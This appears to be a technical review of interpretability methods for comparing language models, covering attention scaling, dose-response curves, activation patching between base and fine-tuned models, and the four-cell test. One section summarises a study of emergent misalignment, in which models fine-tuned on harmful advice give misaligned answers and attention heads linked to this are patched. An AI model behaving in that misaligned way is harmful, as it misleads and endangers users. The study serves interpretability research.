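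They then specified a second set of controls that also excluded layer 17. In each model they drew 20 random sets of six layers, and every one moved less than 0.3 in either direction. Swapping Tulu's layer 17 alone gave an M of 0.68 and 0.64, and swapping it together with the middle layers gave 0.88 and 0.89. These controls are good evidence that most other layers contribute little. But the researchers had found layer 17's role using the same questions, so they already had a reason to exclude it. For Tulu, the results support a change in attention somewhere between layers 10 and 17 better than a change specific to the middle six.

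The result also held for two cue types that were not used to choose the heads. The checkpoints differed measurably in three of the four combinations of model and cue type, and in those three the swap gave an M of 0.48 to 0.78. One random control in Tulu reached 0.47, which broke another preset rule.

An attention pattern depends on queries, which come from the attending position, and keys, which come from the positions it can attend to. Swapping only the queries gave an M of 0.57 and 0.54 in OLMo and 0.50 and 0.46 in Tulu. Swapping the values, which determine what a head takes from a position, also moved 0.38 and 0.33 of the difference in Tulu.

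### Matching attention without looking at behaviour

The pattern swap equalises all attention in the chosen layers, including attention unrelated to the cue. Gupta and colleagues tested strength more directly by scaling attention to the cue in every layer. They chose the scaling factor that brought the recipient's reader attention rate closest to the donor's on 44 calibration questions. They then measured the rate on 44 held-out questions, and susceptibility on the 24 to 26 of these that both checkpoints answered correctly without a cue.

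| Model and recipient | Factor | Recipient's rate, before and after | Donor's rate | M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, RL | 0.85 | 0.477, 0.434 | 0.432 | 0.51 (0.30 to 1.00) |
| Tulu, DPO | 1.3 | 0.432, 0.468 | 0.477 | 0.80 (0.50 to 1.52) |
| OLMo, RL | 0.7 | 0.714, 0.631 | 0.674 | 1.39 (1.11 to 1.72) |
| OLMo, DPO | 1.7 | 0.674, 0.737 | 0.714 | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.62) |

The OLMo scaling overshot on the held-out questions, moving the rate by 2.1 times the gap in one direction and 1.6 times in the other, so the values of M above 1 may not reflect a readout that works against the difference in strength. If behaviour is proportional to the change in attention, an exact match would have given an M of about 0.67 and 0.78. The Tulu match was closer, but the checkpoints' susceptibility differed by only 0.06, which gives M a small denominator and intervals too wide to distinguish the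 two directions. The results did not meet the preset rule that M reach 0.6 in all four cases.

To locate the effect, Gupta and colleagues repeated the matching while scaling only one part of the model at a time. They used 121 questions for calibration and held out another 121.

| Part scaled | Tulu, RL recipient | Tulu, DPO recipient | OLMo, RL recipient | OLMo, DPO recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
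| Six middle layers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| All heads in the reader layers | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three reader heads | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Scaling Tulu's reader heads brought their attention to the target but didn't move behaviour towards the donor. Unequal attention in these heads therefore doesn't explain the difference between the Tulu checkpoints, while in OLMo it may explain somewhat less than half. The high M for the middle layers isn't evidence about the readers' strength, because the readers' rate was used only to choose how far to scale up the middle layers, and that scaling also changed much else in the computation leading to the answer.

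The gauge is also partly circular. The reader attention rate partly reflects the chosen answer, so matching the rate partly matches behaviour, which pushes M towards 1. Tulu's reader heads show that a matched rate doesn't guarantee matched behaviour, but the pattern swap's 0.61 to 0.73 is still the safer estimate for the middle layers because it used no gauge.

In the controls for this test, a low M is uninformative because the strengths were never equal. Random sets of layers, and the layers just below the middle six, closed at most 43% of the gap in reader attention, and the layers above the readers couldn't affect it at all. Gupta and colleagues accepted a match if the rate came within 0.05 of the target, but the gaps were only 0.052 and 0.047, so an OLMo checkpoint could pass without any scaling. The tolerance needs to be a small fraction of the gap.

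In all, thirteen of the study's preset rules failed, and the paper lists each one. The heads also matter less outside multiple choice. In Gemma-2-2B, resetting them on open questions reversed 15.6% of the answers that a user's stated belief had changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 7.1%, and resetting random heads reversed almost as many.

### Dose-response curves

Matching two models at one strength shows their difference at that strength only. Scaling the mechanism through a range of strengths gives a dose-response curve for each model, and comparing the curves shows whether the difference grows, shrinks or reverses as the strength increases. Gupta and colleagues did this on plain text for the base versions of Tulu and OLMo by scaling the middle layers' attention to the cue.

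| Factor | Susceptibility, Tulu's base | Susceptibility, OLMo's base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Both curves flatten. Between factors of 0 and 1, OLMo's susceptibility rises by 0.30 and Tulu's by 0.13, but between 1 and 4, OLMo's doesn't rise at all. The ranking of the two models would therefore reverse depending on whether the comparison used responses to extra attention or to its removal.

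The effect can also fall as the scaling factor rises. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, scaled attention in two GPT-2 heads on prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact. One prompt gives Indonesian as the official language of Australia before asking what the official language is. Out of 10,000 prompts, the model gave the true answer 412 times without intervention, 5,274 times with a factor of 10, and 70 times with a factor of 100. At 100, it mostly gave neither the true answer nor the false one. A factor of 5 worked better than 10 when the false statement and the sentence asking for the fact had different structures, so a factor calibrated on one kind of prompt may not suit another.

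The direction of the curve depends on which behaviour is measured. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the falsehood with the truth, strengthening the same heads made correct answers less common, which suggests that the heads suppress copying in general. Scaling attention to cues by a factor of 0.1 in Gemma-2-2B had a similar side effect. It removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues added.

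### Cultural binding heads in eight models

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, give the fullest set of curves for base and instruct models. They used questions such as which of two equally experienced people a festival should choose to speak on Feng Shui: a Chinese person, a white American, or either. For each question they compared the model's preference for "either" when a related identity was among the options with its preference when both identities were unrelated. Preference is

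S = ln(P(c) / (P(a) + P(b)))

where c is the answer "either". (This S is a measure of behaviour, unlike the S for strength in Y = a + gS.) The average change in S between the two versions is what they call binding strength. Since it comes from the model's output, it corresponds to Y.

They found two or three heads in each instruct model whose attention from the identities to the cultural item distinguished the two versions. Blocking the related identity's attention to the item in these heads reduced the behavioural effect by 12% to 23% in the instruct models. In the base models, the same heads accounted for 9% to 17%. To obtain curves, they scaled the part of each head's output that depends on this attention:

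o_scaled = o_blocked + α(o_normal − o_blocked)

A factor of 0 blocks the attention, 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. The table shows the natural behavioural effect and its percentage change at other factors.

| Model | Natural effect | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 3.45 | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.044 | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
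| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 1.95 | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.192 | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.98 | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.049 | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instruct | 0.91 | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, base | 0.103 | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |

The curves for both Gemma models and the instruct versions of Mistral and Nemo rise throughout. The base versions of Mistral and Nemo level off and dip slightly. Both Llama curves turn down between 2 and 3, and the instruct version ends below its natural level. A single slope would describe the Gemma models fairly well but hide the reversal in Llama.

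Floro and Benedetto conclude that instruction tuning amplifies a mechanism that pretraining had already created. The natural effect is 9 to 78 times larger in the instruct models, but the curves can't show whether the heads became stronger or the readout more sensitive. The factor α is relative to each model's own natural level, so α = 1 can mean a weak signal in the base model and a strong one in the instruct model. The percentage changes can't distinguish the two explanations either, because the readout's sensitivity cancels when we divide one effect by another in the same model.

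Other results in the study make a change in the readout plausible. If a model gave all three options the same probability, S would be ln(1/2), or −0.69. The base models' averages all lie between −0.52 and −0.85, so they may be giving the options nearly equal scores. When Floro and Benedetto asked directly which identity was associated with an item, the base models ranked the right one first on 80% to 94% of questions, about as often as the instruct models (84% to 93%). But the related identity shifted the base models' scores 9 to 47 times less than the instruct models'. The base models seem to have the information but express it in much smaller score differences, perhaps because they are less used to answering multiple-choice questions. If the instruct models' score differences are larger in general, the binding heads would have a larger effect in those models even if the heads had not changed.

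### Reading two curves at equal strength

To separate strength from readout, the horizontal axis has to show measured strength instead of the scaling factor. For the cultural binding heads, measured strength could be the attention from the related identity to the item, recorded at every scaling factor in both models. The next table uses measured strength for models A and B from the first numerical example.

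| Factor | Strength of A | Behaviour of A | Strength of B | Behaviour of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

A shows more of the behaviour than B at every factor above zero, but B shows more when the models are compared at equal strength. To compare them at a strength of 0.4, we take A at a factor of 0.5 and B at a factor of 1, which gives behaviour values of 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The vertical distance between the curves at a given strength is the readout effect there, plus any gap in the constant a. As before, comparing the distance at two strengths separates the readout effect from the gap in a.

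Measurements rarely fall at the same strengths for both models, so the researcher has to interpolate between neighbouring points. Using the same factor for every prompt gives each prompt a different strength, and if the curve of behaviour against strength bends, the average behaviour over prompts differs from the behaviour at the average strength. Choosing a separate factor for each prompt avoids this.

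A nearly straight curve can be reduced to its slope. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 14 models, steering them by adding a vector to their internal activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the responses for Care, Fairness and Sanctity were nearly linear (R² above 0.97), with slopes of 0.239, 0.191 and 0.187. Such a slope resembles readout gain. Comparing slopes between models requires a common unit of steering, which vector length doesn't provide.

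The sign of a response depends less on units than its size does. Armstrong shifted models' activations a fixed step along the direction that records an earlier "Yes" or "No". This pushed the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions in three base models, 14% to 49% in their instruct versions, and 96% in a later release of Qwen3-4B. If the response rises or falls steadily, changing the step size changes the size of the response but not its sign. These reversals are therefore better evidence of a changed readout than a difference in slope would be.

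### Scaling attention or output, at one position or all

Scaling attention and scaling output can amount to the same thing. Suppose a head gives the chosen tokens a weight of w. Let v_c be the average of what it writes from those tokens and v_r the average from all the others. Its normal output is w·v_c + (1 − w)v_r, and its output with the chosen tokens blocked is v_r. Substituting these into Floro and Benedetto's formula gives

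o_scaled = αw·v_c + (1 − αw)v_r

which is what the head would write if its attention to the chosen tokens were αw. The equivalence ends when αw exceeds 1. With w = 0.4 and α = 3, the chosen tokens have a weight of 1.2 and the others −0.2, which no attention head can produce. High factors may therefore take the model outside its normal range, and this could contribute to the downturn in some curves. Scaling by λ keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

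Campregher and colleagues used a third method. They multiplied an attention weight directly and left the others unchanged, so the weights no longer summed to 1. Multiplying a head's entire output is even cruder, because it also amplifies what the head writes from unrelated tokens.

The strength measure has to change with the intervention. Scaling a head's output leaves its attention unchanged, so the researcher should match on the head's direct contribution rather than its attention score. If the donor's head writes twice as much as the recipient's at full attention, scaling the recipient's attention cannot make up the difference at any value of λ.

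Heads should be scaled at the positions where the mechanism operates. The cultural binding heads act where the model processes an identity, before it reaches the answer, so scaling them only at the last token would miss their effect. Scaling a head at every position avoids this problem but can also change processing unrelated to the behaviour. Campregher and colleagues point to two earlier studies that strengthened heads favouring true answers over false statements in the prompt. One changed attention only at the false word's position and got true answers about half the time. The other, which seems to have changed attention to all positions, never got above 20%. The studies used different models and data, so the choice of positions may not explain the difference.

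In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, scaling the reader heads' attention from only the last token had nearly the same effect as scaling it from all positions. In OLMo, M was 0.36 and 0.37 for the last token, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for all positions, and in Tulu it was near zero in both cases. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the query swap in the middle layers with one fixed shift per layer, the average difference between the checkpoints' queries at the last token. Here the OLMo and Tulu checkpoints differed more. In Tulu, the shift had as much effect as the full query swap, with an M of 0.51 and 0.50. In OLMo, it reached only 0.23 and 0.24, less than half the effect of the full swap. The rest of the swap's effect in OLMo could come from earlier positions, or from differences between prompts that a single average removes.

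## Exchanging earlier and later computation between related models

Scaling a mechanism requires a measure of its strength and a factor that brings it to the right value. If the two models are related, a more direct method is to record the mechanism's output in the donor and insert it into the recipient, so that the recipient's readout receives the same signal from the mechanism as the donor's did. This works only if a given vector means roughly the same thing in both residual streams. Separately trained models don't meet that condition, but a fine-tuned model and its base model usually do, because they share an architecture and fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

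### Giving the base model a stronger signal

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this exchange as cross-model activation patching. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and then ask what one of the boxes contains. Meta's Llama-7B answered 66% of them correctly, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned for arithmetic, each answered 82%.

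In Llama, the task depended on a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group found the position of the right object, another passed this position on, and the last group, the Value Fetcher heads, attended to the object and wrote its name. The same heads did the same jobs in the fine-tuned models, although the full circuits there had 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues ran the same prompts through Llama and a fine-tuned model, and replaced the output of Llama's Value Fetcher heads with the output of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. Llama's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level.

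The fraction of the difference that moved, M, was therefore about 1. Llama's own readout could use the stronger signal as well as the fine-tuned readouts did, so a better readout isn't needed to explain the gap. But the exchange ran in only one direction. Inserting Llama's weaker output into Goat would show whether Goat's readout also does better than Llama's with a weak signal.

The answer also depends on which heads count as the mechanism. Replacing the output of the heads that transmit the position also improved Llama, but by less. If those heads are the mechanism, then the Value Fetcher heads are part of the readout, and the gap that remains after the exchange is a readout effect.

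An exchange can also fail because it transfers the wrong part of the signal. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months, such as which month comes four months after June, and raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. The model represents the numbers in these questions as points on circles, and fine-tuning made the circles cleaner. But copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates on these circles into the base model raised accuracy only to 37.3%.

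This gives an M of about 0.03. The value is low because most of what fine-tuning had added lay outside the circles, not because the base model's readout couldn't use it. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

### The four-cell test

Exchanging whole states means the researcher doesn't have to choose the right heads or directions. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, the researcher takes a base model B and its descendant D, picks a boundary between two layers, and combines the layers before it from one model with the layers after it from the other.

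1. Let both models continue the same prompt, always choosing the likeliest token, until they disagree. Call the descendant's choice t⁺ and the base model's choice t⁻.
2. Record the state that enters the boundary in each model, U_B and U_D, at every position in the text.
3. Run each state through the late layers of each model, L_B and L_D, which gives four combinations.
4. In each combination, measure the margin Y(U, L), which is the logit of t⁺ minus the logit of t⁻.

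Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect after the base model's earlier state and another after the descendant's:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is the difference between them:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is positive, the descendant's late layers work better on their own model's state than on the base model's. If C is near zero, they work about equally well on both. All four combinations use the descendant's final normalisation and output head, so the output head can't cause any of the differences between them.

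| Comparison | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 and its base, on mathematics | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five base and instruct pairs, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers raise the margin by more than three logits even when the earlier state comes from a model without that training. The late layers of the instruct models have about three times as much effect when the earlier state comes from their own model. C was positive in all five pairs, from +1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to +2.53 in Mistral-7B.

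The size of the change doesn't predict the interaction, as OpenMath2 shows, and models with the same base can have different interactions. Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B tested on the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final Tulu checkpoint. Two further versions, trained on additional code or biomedical text, had learned measurably from that text but had interactions of about zero on these prompts.

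### What the interaction measures

Suppose the earlier state supplies the mechanism's strength S, and the late layers supply the gain g and the constant a. On a straight line, the two replacement effects are then

Δ_B = (a_D − a_B) + (g_D − g_B)S_B

Δ_D = (a_D − a_B) + (g_D − g_B)S_D

and C is (g_D − g_B)(S_D − S_B), the same interaction as in the three-part decomposition. C is zero if the gains are equal, but also if the strengths are equal. OpenMath2's late layers may simply favour the tokens of mathematical answers whatever the earlier state contains, which would be a change in a. They may also have a different gain, if the earlier states of the two models hardly differ in strength on these prompts. The test doesn't distinguish these cases.

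A large C is ambiguous too, because C is the product of the difference in strength and the difference in readout. Doubling the difference in strength doubles C, even if the change that fine-tuning made to the late layers stays the same. Researchers can't use the interaction to measure how much two readouts differ unless they also know how much the strengths differ.

The study's controlled experiment may be an example of this. It fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version of each model learned to respond to ordinary instructions, and the other to meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Both versions were trained on the same answers for the same number of steps, and both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The table gives the interaction for three training runs of each.

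| Model and run | Ordinary instruction | Meaningless code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, so two models can learn the same answers and still split the computation differently between earlier and later layers. The paper suggests that a familiar instruction already evokes the right format in the base model's earlier state, while a new code does not. If so, the strength S_B would be close to S_D for the instruction and close to zero for the code. The interaction would then be larger for the code even if both versions had learned identical late layers.

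This account doesn't explain why most of the Llama values are negative. The descendant's earlier layers may have already determined the format, leaving the late layers little to add. The size of the difference also depends on how it is scored. When scored by the logit of the correct token alone instead of the margin, the average difference was +2.15 in Qwen, with a 95% interval that only just excluded zero, and +4.13 in Llama.

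The interaction can also be positive simply because both hybrids (the runs that combine parts of two models) work badly. The test looks at positions where the descendant prefers t⁺ and the base model prefers t⁻. Suppose the descendant's margin is +3 and the base model's is −1, and mixing disrupts the computation so much that both hybrids score zero. Then Δ_B is 1, Δ_D is 3 and C is 2, which is close to the average for the instruct pairs. The OpenMath2 result shows that mixing doesn't always produce this pattern, but instruct models may have moved further from their base models. Measuring how well each hybrid predicts ordinary text would help rule out this explanation.

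### An earlier state is more than a mechanism

Treating the earlier state as the mechanism and the late layers as the readout is an interpretation that the exchange doesn't test. The state at the boundary contains everything the earlier layers have written at every position, including the topic, the format of the request and the output of many other heads, so a difference between two states can't be attributed to the strength of one head. The same problem affects studies that replace the state at one layer at a time, as *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does for a base model and a version tuned on human preferences. If the replaced state is the full residual stream, the result reflects everything the donor has computed up to that layer.

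Laubrock provides evidence that depth can be a poor guide to what belongs to the readout. He asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and used d′ to measure how well their answers separated the two. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the models ordered the texts the wrong way. For summaries of textbook chapters, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2, and from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, an open Swiss model. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, separated the summaries with a median d′ of 3.70 across models, so those states did contain the information needed to tell them apart.

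The models represented the difference between the texts but didn't use it in their answers. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of the other and found that the weights responsible for the decline were in the early layers, although the failure looks like a readout problem. From the middle of the network onwards, exchanging the states at the question that followed the text transferred the decline between checkpoints, but exchanging the states at the text itself did not. A four-cell test with a boundary at 60% of the depth would count this change as part of the earlier state, so a researcher who equates that state with the mechanism would draw the wrong conclusion.

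Dividing a model by position can therefore be more informative than dividing it by depth. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 behaviours, then exchanged the KV cache between the base and fine-tuned versions in both directions. The cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which later tokens read through attention. If the base model shows a behaviour when it uses the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour. If the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it uses the base model's cache, it relies on its own cache for that behaviour.

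Habits such as always answering in German mostly passed both tests, so fine-tuning had put them largely into the processing of the prompt. Skills such as converting sentences into a structured format mostly failed both, which places them in the weights that generate the answer. Llama was an exception for step-by-step reasoning, where the stored values were sufficient but the fine-tuned model didn't rely on them. An exchange in only one direction would have missed this. The division also depended on the training, since fine-tuned models relied less on their stored values after training with a higher learning rate.

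### Head outputs in three misaligned models

A narrower exchange replaces only the output of the heads under study in the recipient model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on subjects unrelated to its training.

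The attention heads in the medical, finance and sports models were ranked by how far each head's output moved the original Qwen model's state towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing the outputs of a model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model.

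Haseeb and Tahir then exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between the models. They measured behaviour as S, a model's preference for a fixed misaligned response over an aligned one, in average log-probability per token. (As in the study of cultural binding heads, this S isn't mechanism strength.) For donor A and recipient M, they calculated

R = (S_A→M − S_B→M) / (S_M − S_B→M)

where S_M is the recipient's normal preference, S_A→M its preference with the donor's head outputs, and S_B→M its preference with those of the original model. R is 1 if the donor's heads have the same effect as the recipient's own. They reported it for a prompt only if the denominator was larger than 0.01 in absolute value, since a ratio means little when the recipient's own heads have almost no effect. The rule excluded one of the nine prompts for the finance model and none for the other two.

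| Donor and recipient | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical to finance | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| Medical to sports | 0.83 | 0.57 to 1.08 |
| Finance to medical | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.47 |
| Finance to sports | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.34 |
| Sports to medical | 1.19 | 0.78 to 1.67 |
| Sports to finance | 0.98 | 0.79 to 1.18 |

The heads are largely interchangeable. But R is a poor measure of differences in readout, because its numerator and denominator both pass through the same recipient. If the recipient's response is linear, its gain cancels, and R compares only the strength of the two sets of heads.

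The preferences themselves are more informative, so the next table shows how much each recipient's preference changes when each donor's outputs replace the original model's, averaged over all nine prompts.

| Source of the head outputs | Effect in medical model | Effect in finance model | Effect in sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Finance model | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
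| Sports model | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Each column holds the recipient fixed and varies the heads, while each row holds the heads fixed and varies the recipient. With their own heads, the effect is 0.057 in the medical model and 0.120 in the finance model. The finance model's heads have an effect of only 0.058 in the medical model, so the medical model seems to respond less to the same output. Without the exchange, we might conclude that the medical model's heads are half as strong.

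However, the table doesn't fit a single strength multiplied by a single gain, which would give every column the same proportions. The donors are almost equal in the medical model but clearly unequal in the finance model. The heads may write several things, and the medical model may respond to only some of them.

These results come from only nine prompts, and one of them accounts for about a third of the effect in the finance model. The ratios are unstable even with the exclusion rule. R for sports to medical is 1.19 when we average the ratios of individual prompts, but 0.96 when we divide the average effects. Most of the difference comes from one prompt where the medical model's own heads had an effect of only about 0.02, which gave a ratio of 2.73. The medical model also produced all the responses used in the test, so the comparison may favour it.

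Exchanging head outputs doesn't show where a difference originated. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look important because it passes on a signal from earlier layers. This limitation doesn't matter much when comparing readouts, since the readout receives the same output either way.

### Changing only the output head

The smallest readout that a researcher can exchange is the output head. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the final hidden state from one training checkpoint and decoded it with the output head of another. If h^(t) is the state at checkpoint t and W^(s) is the output head at checkpoint s, the logits are

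ℓ^(t,s) = W^(s) h^(t)

No layer comes between the state and the output head, so when two heads give different logits for the same state, the difference is a readout effect. If h is the state and w is a token's row in the output head, both at the earlier checkpoint, then the token's logit changes by Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw between the two checkpoints. These terms are again the contributions of the state, the readout and their interaction.

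In Pythia-1B at step 1,000 of training, the model's own output head continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", while the output head from the end of training ranks the correct "are" higher for the same hidden state. Over a set of such sentences, the final head raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the head from step 1,000 also lowered the prediction loss from the hidden states at steps 256 and 512, by 1.50 and 0.15 nats respectively.

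A delay in the output head doesn't fully explain late behaviour. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe on the hidden state classified the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly. But the model chose the right verb no more often than chance, whether it used its own output head or one from any other intermediate checkpoint. The hidden state contained the information in a direction that none of these heads used.

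To test whether the output head's development matters, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the head learned. The gap between what a probe could decode and what the model predicted closed by step 2,048 with the slowest head and by step 1,024 with the others. The final losses were almost equal. Each model was trained only once and had 31 million parameters, about 42% of them in the output head, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

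In Pythia, the output head changes most between about steps 500 and 1,600. Trott found that attention to the previous token emerges within this period, around step 1,000. Researchers who match checkpoints by strength and use ones from this period could mistake an immature output head for a difference in the later layers. An immature output head also affects copying scores and direct contributions, because both pass through it.

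### Coordinates, unfamiliar states and boundaries

All these exchanges assume that the two models use the same coordinates. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that their models were compatible, since fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions or changed its scale. One check is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that best lines up one set of vectors with another. *Same Targets, Different Computation* fitted such an alignment on half of the prompts and repeated the test on the other half. The average interaction for the five instruct pairs was +1.61 before alignment and +1.62 after, so an overall rotation between the models can't explain the interaction.

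The same check was less reassuring for the output head. After He and colleagues rotated Pythia's final output head to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible, its accuracy on verbs fell from 0.925 to 0.566, below the 0.800 of the model's own head. The two checkpoints belong to one training run, so rotation may not be the right correction and could remove real learning along with differences in coordinates. Still, an improvement that becomes a loss after alignment is weak evidence. The improvement on Wikipedia text remained after alignment.

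Laubrock compared the activations of base and post-trained checkpoints using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. This measure ignores rotations, so it can miss a mismatch in coordinates. Two models could get a perfect score even if the later layers of one couldn't work with the activations of the other. His other checks are more relevant. He measured how well each hybrid predicted 40 texts, and confirmed that hybrids made almost entirely from one checkpoint behaved like that checkpoint, with d′ within 0.05 of the checkpoint's own value in 15 of 16 cases.

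Even in shared coordinates, a recipient may receive a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use. In one of Loos and Eberle's tests, where fine-tuned models parsed sentences using values stored by the base model, 17% to 41% of the answers collapsed into repetition. From the number of correct answers alone, one might conclude that the fine-tuned models needed their own values, but some of the drop may only reflect this collapse. Laubrock points to another sign of trouble, a hybrid whose behaviour lies outside the range of the two original models, which corresponds to an M below 0 or above 1. Such values can also arise when readouts differ, as in the first numerical example, so they are a reason to inspect the hybrid's output rather than discard it.

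The choice of boundary determines what counts as the readout. For the instruct pairs, the average interaction was +1.80 with the boundary at half the depth, +1.15 at 80% and +0.34 when only the last layer came after it. The sign was the same at every boundary, but the size changed more than fivefold. The boundary for studying a particular mechanism should come after the mechanism's last head and before the layers that use its output, but such a boundary may not exist. For example, two of the heads shared by the misaligned models are in layer 21 and one is in layer 18, so the layers between them both receive the mechanism's output and contribute to it. Exchanging the heads' outputs individually avoids having to assign these layers to one side of a boundary.

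### Models with different architectures

Two unrelated models can't exchange states directly, because their residual streams have different widths and different coordinates. The researcher first has to fit a map between them, usually a linear one of the form

h_B ≈ M_A→B h_A + b

from the activations of both models on the same texts. (This M is a matrix, not the fraction of a difference that moves.) Such maps can transfer individual directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used one to carry vectors that change the language of a model's answers from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map on the rows of the output heads and steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from smaller ones.

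The correct formula depends on what the researcher transfers. A vector that the researcher adds to the activations goes through the map from A to B. A probe w_A, which turns a state into a score, needs the map in the opposite direction, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains:

w_A→B = (M_B→A)ᵀ w_A

The researcher has to fit this second map separately, because a map between spaces of different widths has no inverse.

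These methods can show that a direction does a similar job in two models, but they don't preserve mechanism strength. Suppose a signal has a strength of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B on the same texts. A linear map fitted to predict B's activations from A's will halve the signal, so it arrives in B at B's usual strength. Because the map has removed the difference in strength, B behaves as it normally does, and strength appears to make no difference.

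An orthogonal map can't stretch or shrink individual directions, so it avoids this particular problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such maps to transfer concepts between models. It tests them on concepts left out of the fitting and compares them with maps fitted on shuffled pairs. But it adapts the size of each push to the receiving model, so its transfers also test a signal's direction but not its natural strength.

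Fitting the map to behaviour instead of activations creates a further problem, because the recipient's good behaviour then doesn't show that its readout would have responded properly to the donor's signal. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a trained connection to join the early layers of one image-recognition network to the late layers of another. Some combinations were highly accurate even when the layer supplying the state came much later in its own network than the layer receiving it. They suspected that the connection, instead of matching the two representations, had produced a different one that happened to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise found that maps trained on task performance can produce states unlike any the receiving network normally has, and examined fitting the map directly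 to the activations as an alternative.

For unrelated models, it is therefore safer to leave each mechanism in its own model and compare the two dose-response curves at equal strength.

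## Checking the match and stating the result

Researchers can learn about the readout from a comparison at equal strength only if the strengths were equal and nothing else changed with them. They can run five checks, in this order.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Strength is equal on a second measure | The models still differ on that measure by enough to shift behaviour |
| Control heads don't produce the effect | Changing similar heads moves behaviour about as much |
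| Other heads haven't compensated | The total strength of all heads doing the job still differs |
| Behaviour is at neither floor nor ceiling | Behaviour can move in only one direction |
| Other performance is intact | Unusable answers become more common, or unrelated tasks suffer |

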